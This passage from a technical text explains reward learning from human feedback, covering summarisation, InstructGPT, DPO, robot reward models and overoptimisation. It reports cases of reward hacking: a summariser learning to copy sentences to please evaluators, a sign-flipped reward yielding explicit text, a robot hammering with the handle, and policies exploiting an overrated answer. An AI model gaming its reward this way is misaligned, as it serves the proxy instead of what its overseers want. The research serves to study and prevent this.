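The other two tasks were to summarise Reddit posts and to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Each task used 60,000 comparisons, and the results looked too good.

| Result for the trained summariser | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the human-written reference | 96% | 84% |
| Preferred to the first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
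| Sentences copied whole from the text | 71% | 98% |
| Summaries judged accurate by the researchers | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The model had learned to copy sentences and skip irrelevant openings such as greetings. This made its summaries accurate, while a model that had only imitated human summaries was accurate in 8 of 30 cases for Reddit and 19 of 30 for news, because it paraphrased badly. The instructions told evaluators to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some evaluators checked for copied text because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy. The reward model then learned to reward copying itself.

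ROUGE gave the copying model a lower score than the imitation model on both datasets, although evaluators preferred the copying model in 97% of Reddit cases and 80% of news cases. The researchers wanted true summaries written in new words, and neither ROUGE nor the evaluators' preferences matched that goal.

Continuing to collect comparisons during training helped with summarization, as it had in Atari. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries about 65% of the time over those of a model trained only on comparisons of the original policy's outputs. Continued collection made no difference for the style tasks.

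During one training run, a programming error flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text evaluators liked least. That would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the text stayed fluent. The researchers had told evaluators to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving every evaluator a way to stop the process, like the cord that Toyota's workers can pull to halt an assembly line.

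### Better summaries than the references

Stiennon and colleagues returned to the Reddit task with larger models and closer supervision of the evaluators. They collected comparisons in large batches between rounds of training, answered evaluators' questions in a chat room and checked their judgements throughout. The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons.

Evaluators preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated the references. For a version with 6.7 billion parameters, the figure was about 65% after a correction for its longer summaries. The references were Reddit users' own summaries of their posts, not the work of professional writers. The project took thousands of hours of evaluators' time, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equal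 amount of high-quality demonstrations, so the experiment can't show whether comparisons were a better use of those hours.

They also compared ROUGE with the learned reward. For each post, they generated several summaries, kept the one with the highest score, and asked evaluators to judge its quality. Choosing from more summaries optimizes more strongly for the measure. Quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models, although optimizing too strongly for a learned reward also makes summaries worse.

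ROUGE became less useful as the summaries improved. It agreed with evaluators on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the imitation models, but on only about 50%, or chance level, for summaries from the model trained on human feedback. Likelihood did no better on those summaries, while the reward models still agreed with evaluators 62% of the time. The reward models could also detect errors that word overlap misses. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in reference summaries, the larger reward model preferred the original 97% of the time.

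### InstructGPT

Unlike summarization tasks, most requests to a general assistant have no reference answer to compare a response with. Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to these requests. They started from GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, and hired about 40 contractors. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers.

| Stage | Prompts | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
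| Imitation | About 13,000 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,000 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 | Nothing |

A ranking of four answers contains 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the reward model learned from between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt at once.

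Evaluators preferred answers from the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those from GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. When both had 175 billion, evaluators preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included instructions and examples. Some of this gain came from imitation, and reinforcement learning added a further improvement. The evaluators were contractors who had also supplied the training data, which could have favoured InstructGPT, but a separate group who had supplied none gave similar verdicts.

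Another comparison shows why automatic measures had been too narrow. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks, many of which a program can easily grade. Evaluators preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Classification and question answering, which are common in such collections, made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

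Training on human feedback made the model worse at some of the public tasks. Ouyang and colleagues reduced this decline by mixing in updates on the original training text.

### The best policy under the penalty

PPO searches for a good policy by trial and error, but the penalised objective has an exact solution. For a given reward $r$, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

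The sum $Z(x)$ runs over all possible answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Putting this into the objective for a prompt $x$ cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

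$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Suppose the starting model writes a false summary 90% of the time and a true one 10% of the time, and the true one's reward is 2 higher. With $\beta = 1$, the true summary's weight relative to the false one grows by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, and its probability rises from 10% to 45%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probability rises to 86%. The optimum only reweights answers the starting model could already write, so an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. An answer with a starting probability of one in a million needs a reward about $13.8\beta$ higher than the usual answers to become as likely as all of them together.

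Computing $Z(x)$ exactly would require a sum over every possible text, which is infeasible, so the formula doesn't provide the policy directly. Ziegler and colleagues estimated $Z(x)$ by sampling in a small experiment and used the estimate to check PPO. After 2 million answers, the trained policy was still well short of the best reward achievable at the same divergence, though further training closed most of the gap.

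### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid computing $Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and two answers to the same prompt have the same $Z(x)$. If the expression for $r$ above goes into the Bradley–Terry loss, the $Z(x)$ terms cancel:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

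Here $y_w$ is the answer the evaluator preferred, $y_l$ is the other one and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The only models in this loss are the policy and the starting model, so developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons, as if it were a classifier. The quantity $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ serves as an *implicit reward*, in contrast to the explicit reward of a separate model.

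Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. As with a reward model, the size of the update depends on how wrong the prediction was. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. The implicit rewards then differ by $0.1 \times (\ln 2 + \ln 2)$, or 0.14, which predicts that the evaluator prefers the first answer 53% of the time. To predict 73%, training has to increase the ratio between the two probabilities by a factor of about 22,000, which it can do by making each token of a 100-token preferred answer about 10% more likely.

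In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time.

DPO also saves computing because its basic version generates no new text during training. This matters most when each attempt uses a lot of resources. *OffSeeker* (2026) used DPO to train AI agents for long research tasks, so they didn't have to search online throughout training. It had the starting model attempt each task several times and paired the two best attempts with the two worst, which produced about 21,000 pairs.

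### What DPO loses

Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF with a separate reward model produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum. The reward model learns only from the comparisons, so it cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do, and the policy's new answers add none. In practice, however, methods that use a reward model to judge new answers usually do better than DPO.

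Lanchantin and colleagues measured how much the new answers contribute. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and varied how often DPO received new answers from the current policy. They also tested GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. A program checked the maths answers, and a reward model ranked the chat answers in every version, including the one that used only old answers.

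| Training method | Maths problems solved (Math500) | Chat win rate (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO, all answers generated in advance | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, generating model updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, generating model updated every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Most of the difference came from using fresh answers, not from the choice between DPO and a policy gradient. GPT-4 judged the chat answers, so people might notice less of a difference than the second column shows. The maths results, which do not have this weakness, show the same pattern with a smaller gap.

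Fresh answers may not be the whole explanation. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same comparisons, and the explicit one judged newly generated answers more accurately. They also trained a policy without fresh answers, adding the explicit model's estimates, such as an 80% chance that the first answer is better, to the usual all-or-nothing labels. This worked about as well as repeated rounds of DPO with new answers and took about 42% less time. In their controlled experiments, the true preferences came from another explicit reward model, which may have made them easier for an explicit model to learn. However, the method also did well on standard chat benchmarks.

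Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute the difference to implicit rewards' dependence on exact wording. An implicit reward is a sum over the tokens in an answer, so raising it for one answer may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. An explicit reward depends on the network's internal representation, which can be similar for two texts that mean the same thing. In their experiments, implicit rewards were less accurate than explicit ones on paraphrased or translated answers, but equally or more accurate when the subject changed from general chat to maths or code.

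Swamy and colleagues favour another explanation, that learning to recognise a good answer is easier than learning to write one. A reward model only has to recognise good answers, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are best under some simple reward. Razin and colleagues dispute a related argument, that implicit rewards are less accurate because the same model must also learn to write the answers. They trained a model to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are much harder to find than to check. Its implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of new cases, although the model could not produce a single correct route. This result rules out one reason for poor implicit rewards, but it doesn't refute Swamy and colleagues' account of why the search for a policy becomes easier.

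Which method works better may also depend on the task. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that either method can outperform the other, depending on whether the reward model or the policy is less able to represent the ideal. In a case they construct, where only a few features affect the reward, a separate reward model needs far fewer comparisons.

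### Where human comparisons fit now

Human comparisons now cover a smaller part of training than they did for InstructGPT. In the usual division, as Lanchantin and colleagues described it in 2025, developers still begin with imitation, typically of answers that people wrote. For open-ended requests, such as explanations or pieces of writing, they then use preferences, usually through a reward model that reduces the need for human evaluators. For maths and code they use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result against a known answer or a test.

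Developers still use separate reward models despite the introduction of DPO. Swamy and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers of the most capable models almost always trained one on preference data and then used it to evaluate the policy's new answers. It is harder to establish how much of that preference data still comes from people rather than from other AI models. Lanchantin and colleagues needed no new human judgements for their chat experiments, since an existing reward model scored the answers during training and GPT-4 models evaluated the results.

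Another run combined the two kinds of reward, with a program checking the maths answers and the reward model scoring the chat answers. It gave better average results than either reward alone, and even improved the chat results compared with training on the chat reward only.

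## Learned rewards for robots and simulated bodies

Robots need learned rewards at least as much as chatbots do, but the physical world makes human judgements harder to collect and learned rewards harder to use. A language model can answer exactly the same prompt a thousand times, but after a robot sets a table, somebody has to clear it before the robot can try again, and the plates will never return to exactly the same places.

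### What a physical task adds

Reinforcement learning is slow on physical robots. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm for 10,000 steps, which took up to 45 minutes. At that pace, the 50 million steps that Ibarz and colleagues used to train each Atari system would take about five months of continuous running. Developers therefore usually train the policy to imitate demonstrations first, as they do with language models, and then improve it with reinforcement learning, rather than starting from random behaviour.

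A robot's mistakes can also break things, so the reward has to cover how the robot does a task as well as whether it finishes. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had a robot set a table with two plates, cutlery and a cup. Policies trained only on success or failure learned where each item belonged, but they often dropped the plates instead of putting them down.

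A single reward at the end of a long task gives a learning algorithm little information. Suppose a robot setting a table places each of four items correctly half the time. It will set the whole table correctly once in 16 attempts on average, and the algorithm will receive the same zero for every failure, whether the robot misplaced the first plate or the cup. AlphaGo Zero learned from one result per game by playing millions of games, but a robot would take too long to make that many attempts. Robotics researchers have therefore turned to *progress rewards*, which rise during an attempt as the robot gets closer to the goal and fall as it gets further away.

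*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives several reasons why progress is hard to judge from camera images. An object may be out of view, and a hand in front of an object can appear to be holding it. Small physical changes, such as a grip starting to slip, may not show up without touch or force sensors. The same image can also occur at different stages of a task. If a robot has to move several objects, the second pick looks almost the same as the first, so the reward model needs some record of what has already happened.

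### Marking moments within one episode

In a simulated 3D environment called the Playhouse, one player makes up requests and questions, such as a request for a row of yellow fruit, and a second player tries to carry out the requests and answer the questions. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team trained an AI agent for the second role. The agent first learned to imitate human players, and then the team improved it with a learned reward.

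Evaluators usually judge which of two attempts is better, but they would have had little basis for comparing these recordings because each five-minute episode had its own room layout, conversation and tasks. The team could have started two attempts from the same situation, but long interactions soon diverge, and a real robot's surroundings are hard to restore.

Evaluators instead watched one episode at a time from the agent's viewpoint and clicked on moments of progress or error. If the request was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, they marked picking up the duck and entering the bedroom as positive, and picking up a different object or wandering into another room as negative. They made 5.1 million marks over 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. At five minutes each, the episodes came to about 30,000 hours of recordings, whereas Christiano and colleagues had needed at most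 five hours of human time per task.

The team turned the marks into comparisons between moments of the same episode. A positive mark means that the evaluator prefers the situation after it to the situation before it, and a negative mark means the reverse. The reward model estimates a utility $U(x_{\le t})$ from all the images and dialogue up to time $t$. For two moments $t_1 < t_2$, the *inter-temporal Bradley–Terry* loss is

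$$L = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma\big(U(x_{\le t_2}) - U(x_{\le t_1})\big) & \text{if all marks between them are positive} \\ -\log \sigma\big(U(x_{\le t_1}) - U(x_{\le t_2})\big) & \text{if all marks between them are negative} \\ C\,\big(U(x_{\le t_2}) - U(x_{\le t_1})\big)^2 & \text{if there are no marks between them} \end{cases}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $C$ is a fixed weight. The last case keeps the utility steady while nothing important happens. Training skips pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them.

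The reward at each step is the change in utility:

$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ stands for everything up to time $t$. The utility thus acts like a potential in reward shaping. Without discounting, an agent that keeps picking up the duck and dropping it gains nothing if the utility returns to its old value each time. With the team's discount factor of 0.96, it would gain a little, but less than by holding on to the duck.

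To give the reward model more examples of failure, the team sometimes paired a recording with the wrong instruction or replaced the agent's words with words from another episode. They also trained a second model to predict the marks themselves and used its predictions as rewards. The agent trained on these rewards was better than one trained by imitation alone, but significantly worse than the agent trained on changes in utility.

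Reinforcement learning still required the agent to make new attempts, and training with live people would have taken too much of their time. The team therefore restored the exact starting layout of a recorded episode, which is easy in a simulator, and replayed the human player's words and movements while the agent acted freely. But the recorded player could not answer questions, so the agent had no chance to learn that asking for clarification might help.

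In the final test, people gave the agent instructions live for five minutes at a time and judged whether it carried them out. It succeeded 89% of the time, or 92–93% of the rate of human players in the same role. It succeeded more often than the agent trained by imitation alone and took less time. The team then repeated the process on one task, building towers, with 55,000 new episodes in the first round and 66,000 in the second. After the second round, evaluators rated the agent's towers as successful more often than those of human players.

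The learned reward improved the agent's movement much more than its answers to questions. It also depends on evaluators recognising intermediate progress. If they usually mark a certain action as an error, the agent may avoid that action even when it is the only way to reach a later goal.

### Scripted rewards and people's requests

The team could also compare the learned reward with programmed ones in the Playhouse. For six simple kinds of task, such as lifting an object or counting, a script can generate the request and detect whether the agent has completed it. In one of these, "Position", the agent has to put one named object next to another. The agent trained by imitation stopped improving at this task after about 700,000 updates. Reinforcement learning on the learned reward then roughly doubled the success rate, although the agent never received a reward from the script.

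The team trained another agent on the scripts' rewards for all six tasks, and it did well on those tasks. They then tested the agents on 162 situations from recordings in which people had deliberately tried to give the agent something difficult. Each agent attempted every situation ten times, and evaluators judged the results. The agent trained on scripted rewards scored poorly, while the agent trained on human marks did significantly better than one trained by imitation alone.

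The difference in the variety of training requests probably explains much of this result. The script-trained agent practised a few kinds of request in artificial phrasing, whereas the other agent practised requests that people had made up. The result does not by itself show that the scripts measured their six tasks badly. But covering the same variety with scripts would require somebody to write a completion test for every request. For "set a cup down near you", one of the team's examples, the programmer would have to decide how close the cup must be and allow for the other ways people might phrase the request.

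### Where cheaper labels come from

Few robotics groups could annotate 30,000 hours of recordings. By 2026, several groups were building reward models from vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. These models have already learned from large collections of images what an open drawer or a folded pair of shorts looks like.

The groups got their labels from different sources. Torne and colleagues still asked people for labels. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) took its labels from the order of the frames in each recording, as Liang and colleagues did for much of their data. *ROBOREWARD* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) used other AI models to produce many of its labels and added scores that people had given to real attempts.

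| Reward model | Input | Source of labels | Output | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeform Preference Learning | Video of an attempt and the name of a quality | People | A score for that quality | 239–325 pairs of videos per real task |
| Large Reward Models | One or two images, sometimes with the first image of the attempt, and the task | Time order | Progress in tenths, completion, or which image is closer to the goal | Recordings from 24 datasets |
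| Robometer | Video so far and the task | Time order, and known successes and failures | Progress and success at each frame | Over 1 million recordings from 21 kinds of robot |
| RoboReward | Video of a whole attempt and the task | Other AI models, and some human scores | A score from 1 to 5 | 45,072 scored examples |

The source of the labels matters because only human judgements directly measure what people want. Labels based on time order measure how far a demonstration had run, and labels from another model include that model's mistakes.

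### Asking people what was better

Torne and colleagues found that a single preference is often too crude for a long task. In one task, a robot has to move a piece of toast to a plate with a spatula. If one attempt uses the spatula but drops the toast and another delivers it with only the gripper, evaluators have no clear basis for choosing between them, and their answers become noisy.

In Freeform Preference Learning, evaluators watch two complete attempts and compare them separately on several named qualities, such as speed, hygiene and quality of plating. For some tasks they can make up the names themselves. The reward model takes the name $\ell$ as part of its input and uses the Bradley–Terry formula for each quality:

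$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid \ell) = \sigma\big(r(\tau_1 \mid \ell) - r(\tau_2 \mid \ell)\big)$$

For the toast task, evaluators compared 295 pairs of videos and gave about 1,477 answers under 41 names. Many of the names meant nearly the same thing, so the reward model takes them as text input instead of treating each as a separate category. Answering several questions after watching a pair of videos once nearly halved the time per answer.

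Torne and colleagues kept the scores separate instead of averaging them into a single reward. Their policy learns to imitate every recorded attempt, good or bad, with that attempt's scores included in the policy's instructions. This teaches it what a hygienic or a hasty attempt looks like, so an operator can ask for high scores when using the robot. Training can then be repeated with new attempts and new comparisons. As the robot got better at folding shorts, evaluators shifted their attention from whether it had made each fold to wrinkles and alignment.

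The table gives success rates on a real robot arm. One comparison method used a single overall preference and about as many answers. The other imitated the original demonstrations and the robot's own successful attempts.

| Task | Several named qualities | One overall preference | Imitating successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Plate the toast | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Fold the shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
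| Put a cube in the chosen bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The cube task favours the new method because the task was designed to test whether an operator could choose the bowl by asking for a particular score, which the other methods did not allow. Without that task, the averages are 73%, 39% and 40%, still a large difference. Each result comes from only 20 attempts.

Separate scores also let the policy combine behaviours. In a simulated task, the demonstrations included fast and slow placements on a left peg but only slow ones on a right peg. The policy learned to place the part quickly on the right peg, taking about a third less time than a policy trained on single preferences.

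The method needs new human comparisons for each task. Someone also has to choose which scores to request, and the list of qualities is fixed once the policy has been trained.

### Progress from the order of frames

In a recording of a successful demonstration, later frames usually show the task closer to completion. Liang and colleagues therefore label frame $t$ of a demonstration with $T$ frames as

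$$p_t = \frac{t}{T}$$

Labeling every frame by elapsed time requires no human judgment, but elapsed time is only a rough measure of progress. If a demonstrator spends half the recording lining up a peg with a hole, the label rises steadily to 50% or more while the peg stays outside. Successful demonstrations also contain no failures, although a robot in training fails most of the time.

Wu and colleagues used labels of this kind to train three models. One estimates progress in tenths, one decides whether the task is complete, and one compares two images. The progress model's estimates were off by an average of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the test images were spread evenly over the scale, a model that always answered 0.5 would be off by an average of 0.27. Part of the error may come from the labels, since the test compared the estimates with elapsed time. Measured against the simulator's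 record of progress, the model put pairs in the right order 80% of the time on attempts by the original policy. Reinforcement learning can work with rewards that are wrong in absolute terms if they rise and fall at the right moments.

In simulation, success rose only slightly, from 55.6% after imitation to 58.9% with the learned progress reward. A programmed reward that used the simulator's internal state reached 60.7%. Each figure comes from one trained policy, and repeated evaluations of the same policy varied by two or three points, so the improvement may be partly noise. Adding the three models' outputs gave 55.3%, worse than using any of them alone.

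Large reward models are also slow. The progress model took 0.36 seconds to score an image, and the comparison model took about seven seconds because it first generated its reasoning as text. Wu and colleagues computed a reward only every ten steps and reused it in between.

On real robots, they avoided the delay by scoring recorded attempts afterwards. They collected 60 attempts per task, repeated the best ones in the training data, cut others short just after their point of highest progress, and discarded the worst. Imitating the selected attempts raised success on all four tasks, by 12 to 80 percentage points. The same vision-language model without their extra training scored attempts less reliably. Using its scores gave the best result on pulling a tissue from a box but reduced success on opening a drawer from 47% to 18%.

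### Teaching a reward model about failure

Liang and colleagues' model, Robometer, also learns from the order of frames in a video, but its training adds several kinds of failure. The training teaches it to prefer a successful recording to a failed one of the same task, and to give no credit for a correct action paired with the wrong instruction. It also includes videos that run forwards and then backwards, so that an object appears to leave the place where the robot has just put it, and the label falls as the video rewinds.

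Liang and colleagues used information already in the datasets to choose the better recording, so they needed no new human preferences. People still contributed indirectly by demonstrating tasks and, in one source dataset, scoring attempts. Researchers also checked ten recordings from each source to find where the task ended, because operators often kept recording after finishing.

Liang and colleagues tested versions of the model on robots and scenes outside the training data to see how much the recorded failures helped. They measured how well the final scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. A model trained only on progress labels scored 0.31. Adding comparisons without recorded failures raised this to 0.54, and adding the failures raised it to 0.64. The progress-only model was almost as good as the full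 one at giving rising scores to successful videos, so a test on successes alone would have shown little difference between them.

In reinforcement learning on a real arm, Robometer raised success from 20% to 85% on a simple task and from 20% to 70% on a task with two stages. It also detected when each attempt had succeeded, so people only had to reset the scene. With RoboReward instead, success was 55% on the simple task and 20% on the two-stage task. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt and reinforced the mistake.

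Robometer has no access to contact forces or grip stability, so it can miss a failure until the failure becomes visible. It also works from a small sample of frames, which can leave out an important event in a long task.

### Using another model's opinion

Lee and colleagues gave the successful demonstrations in RoboReward the top score of 5. To create failures and partial successes, they kept the video and had language and vision-language models write a different instruction for it. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a failure if it is to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. Another model then checked whether each score fitted the video. The remaining examples were real attempts that people had scored from 0 to 100, and Lee and colleagues converted those scores to the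 five-point scale.

Training on the artificial failures made the smaller version of RoboReward much more accurate. Its average error was 0.85 points with the full training data and 1.45 points without the artificial failures. People had checked all 2,831 test examples, so this comparison does not rely only on labels written by a model.

The larger version had an average error of 0.67 points, slightly less than GPT-5 mini's 0.69 and well below the 0.91 of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind had trained for robotics. The general models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking may not hold for newer ones. Accuracy also varied greatly between robots, and RoboReward's average error on one two-armed robot was 1.39 points.

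Lee and colleagues then compared learned rewards with rewards from a person in reinforcement learning on a real robot arm. The person gave 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
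| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The person was the best source of reward, and the work required was modest. Training took 6,000 steps, and an attempt lasted at most 70 steps, so the person had to judge at least 86 attempts. Christiano and colleagues had ruled out direct human reward because it would take too much human time, but a person can judge every attempt when the policy starts from good imitation and the robot makes only a few hundred attempts. A reward model becomes more useful when many robots practise at once, or when training needs a reward during the attempt as well as at the end.

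These general reward models are hard to rank because each group's own model came first in its own test. When Wu and colleagues used the other models in their simulation, Robometer raised the success rate from 55.6% to 57.4%, and RoboReward lowered it to 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues warn that a better policy does not prove that a reward measures progress accurately, since the learning algorithm, the starting policy and how the scene is reset all affect the result.

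### A programmed reward with a learned remainder

Developers do not have to choose between programming the whole reward and learning all of it. Ni, Lu and Cai (2026), in *CoRe*, program the parts of a task that are easy to express, such as the distance between a hammer and a nail, and add a learned reward for the rest:

$$r = r_{\text{program}} + r_{\text{learned}}$$

CoRe builds both parts of the reward without human involvement. A language model writes four candidate programs at a time, and a vision-language model compares pairs of short videos of the robot. CoRe keeps the program that agrees with the most comparisons, then has the language model write improved versions. Selecting programs this way is much quicker than training a policy on each candidate. CoRe also uses the comparisons to train a neural network that computes the learned part from images. Both parts stay between −0.5 and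 0.5 so that neither can overwhelm the other.

Ni and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks with rigid objects. The table shows the results for three of them and the average for all seven.

| Reward | Open a drawer | Hammer a nail | Insert a peg | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success test only | 100% | 61% | 0% | 70% |
| Hand-written reward with intermediate terms | 100% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
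| CoRe's program only | 100% | 54% | 88% | 83% |
| CoRe's learned reward only | 89% | 49% | 36% | 59% |
| Both parts of CoRe | 100% | 98% | 100% | 99% |

The combination did much better than either part alone. It only matched the reward that the benchmark's designers had written by hand, so its advantage is that it saves them work. With cloth, rope and water, the learned part was generally more useful than the program, probably because the shape of a crumpled cloth is hard to describe with a few variables.

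The vision-language model's labels were noisy. It chose the video with more progress 51.5% of the time, chose the wrong one 15% of the time and gave no preference for the rest. To keep the robot arm from hiding the objects, Ni and colleagues also made it invisible in the images for the learned reward, which is impossible with a real camera. They used the reward model only in simulation, but ran the finished policies on a real arm, which hammered successfully in 80% of attempts and opened a drawer in 90%.

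### When a written success test is enough

The same experiments show where a hand-written success test is still the better choice. A test of whether the drawer was open led to 100% success, as did equally simple tests for two of the other tasks. For these three tasks, a learned reward could only add work and possible errors. The test has to detect success reliably, which is easy in a simulator and possible on a real robot if sensors track the objects. The robot also has to succeed often enough to learn from its successes. In the peg task it never succeeded, so the test gave it nothing to learn from.

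When success is merely rare, a progress reward can reduce the practice a robot needs without changing the final result. Liang and colleagues chose two simulated tasks on which a plain success signal eventually led to nearly 100% success. With a version of Robometer trained on other tasks in the same simulator, the robot needed only a quarter to half as much practice. That saving matters more on a real arm than in a simulator, where extra practice is easier to run.

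The test must also rule out unwanted ways of passing it. Ni and colleagues found that training for task completion could produce a robot that struck the nail with the hammer's handle. A programmer who notices this can add a condition about which part of the hammer touches the nail. Human judgement becomes hard to replace when the list of conditions keeps growing, or when nobody can express them as sensor measurements. The simulated backflip was such a task, and so is putting down a plate carefully.

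## What happens when a learned reward is optimised hard

A reward model that improves a policy at first can still fail if training goes on long enough. The predicted reward, called the *proxy reward*, keeps rising, while the quality that people would see rises, levels off and then falls. Training past that peak is called *overoptimisation*. The standard by which researchers judge the result, such as fresh human ratings, is called the *gold reward*. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) offers a practical way to spot overoptimisation, which is to check whether the proxy reward rises between two stages of training while an independent measure of task performance falls.

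Overoptimisation is different from overfitting. An overfitted reward model has learned quirks of its training comparisons, so it does badly on held-out comparisons of the same kind. A reward model can do well on held-out comparisons and still lead to overoptimisation, as happened with the simulated arm that spun instead of reaching its target.

Unstable training can ruin a policy even when the reward is right. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained language models directly on scores from the expert they were meant to satisfy, a stronger AI model, so there was no proxy to exploit. Long training still led to mode collapse, in which a model writes much the same thing every time.

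When a system hacks a programmed score, as the boat in CoastRunners did, the fault is in a rule that people wrote, and they can read it to see why circling earns a high score. A learned reward can be hacked even if people judged every comparison correctly, because the network can wrongly score behaviour they never judged.

### How a rare mistake becomes the usual answer

A reward model is most accurate on behaviour like that in its training data. Reinforcement learning then searches for whatever scores highest, including rare behaviour that the reward model overrates. The best policy under a KL penalty, $\pi \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{\hat r/\beta}$, shows how this happens. Suppose a language model can give three answers to a question. The reward model scores the good and fair answers perfectly but greatly overrates a flashy one that the starting model almost never writes.

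| Answer | True quality | Proxy reward | Starting probability | Probability at β = 0.25 | Probability at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0.9 | 49.9% | 74.3% | 37.5% |
| Fair | 0.6 | 0.6 | 49.9% | 22.4% | 1.9% |
| Flashy | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.2% | 3.3% | 60.6% |

These probabilities give the following averages:

| Optimisation | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.75 |
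| β = 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.41 | 1.26 |

At β = 0.25, most of the change is from fair answers to good ones, a pair the reward model ranks correctly. This value of β is very close to the best for true quality. With a weaker penalty, the flashy answer comes to dominate. Its probability relative to that of the good answer grows by a factor of $e^{0.6/\beta}$, which is 11 at β = 0.25 and 403 at β = 0.1.

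The reward model is the same in every row. If developers tested it on pairs of answers from the starting model, only about 0.4% of the pairs would include the flashy answer, and the reward model would rank all the other pairs correctly.

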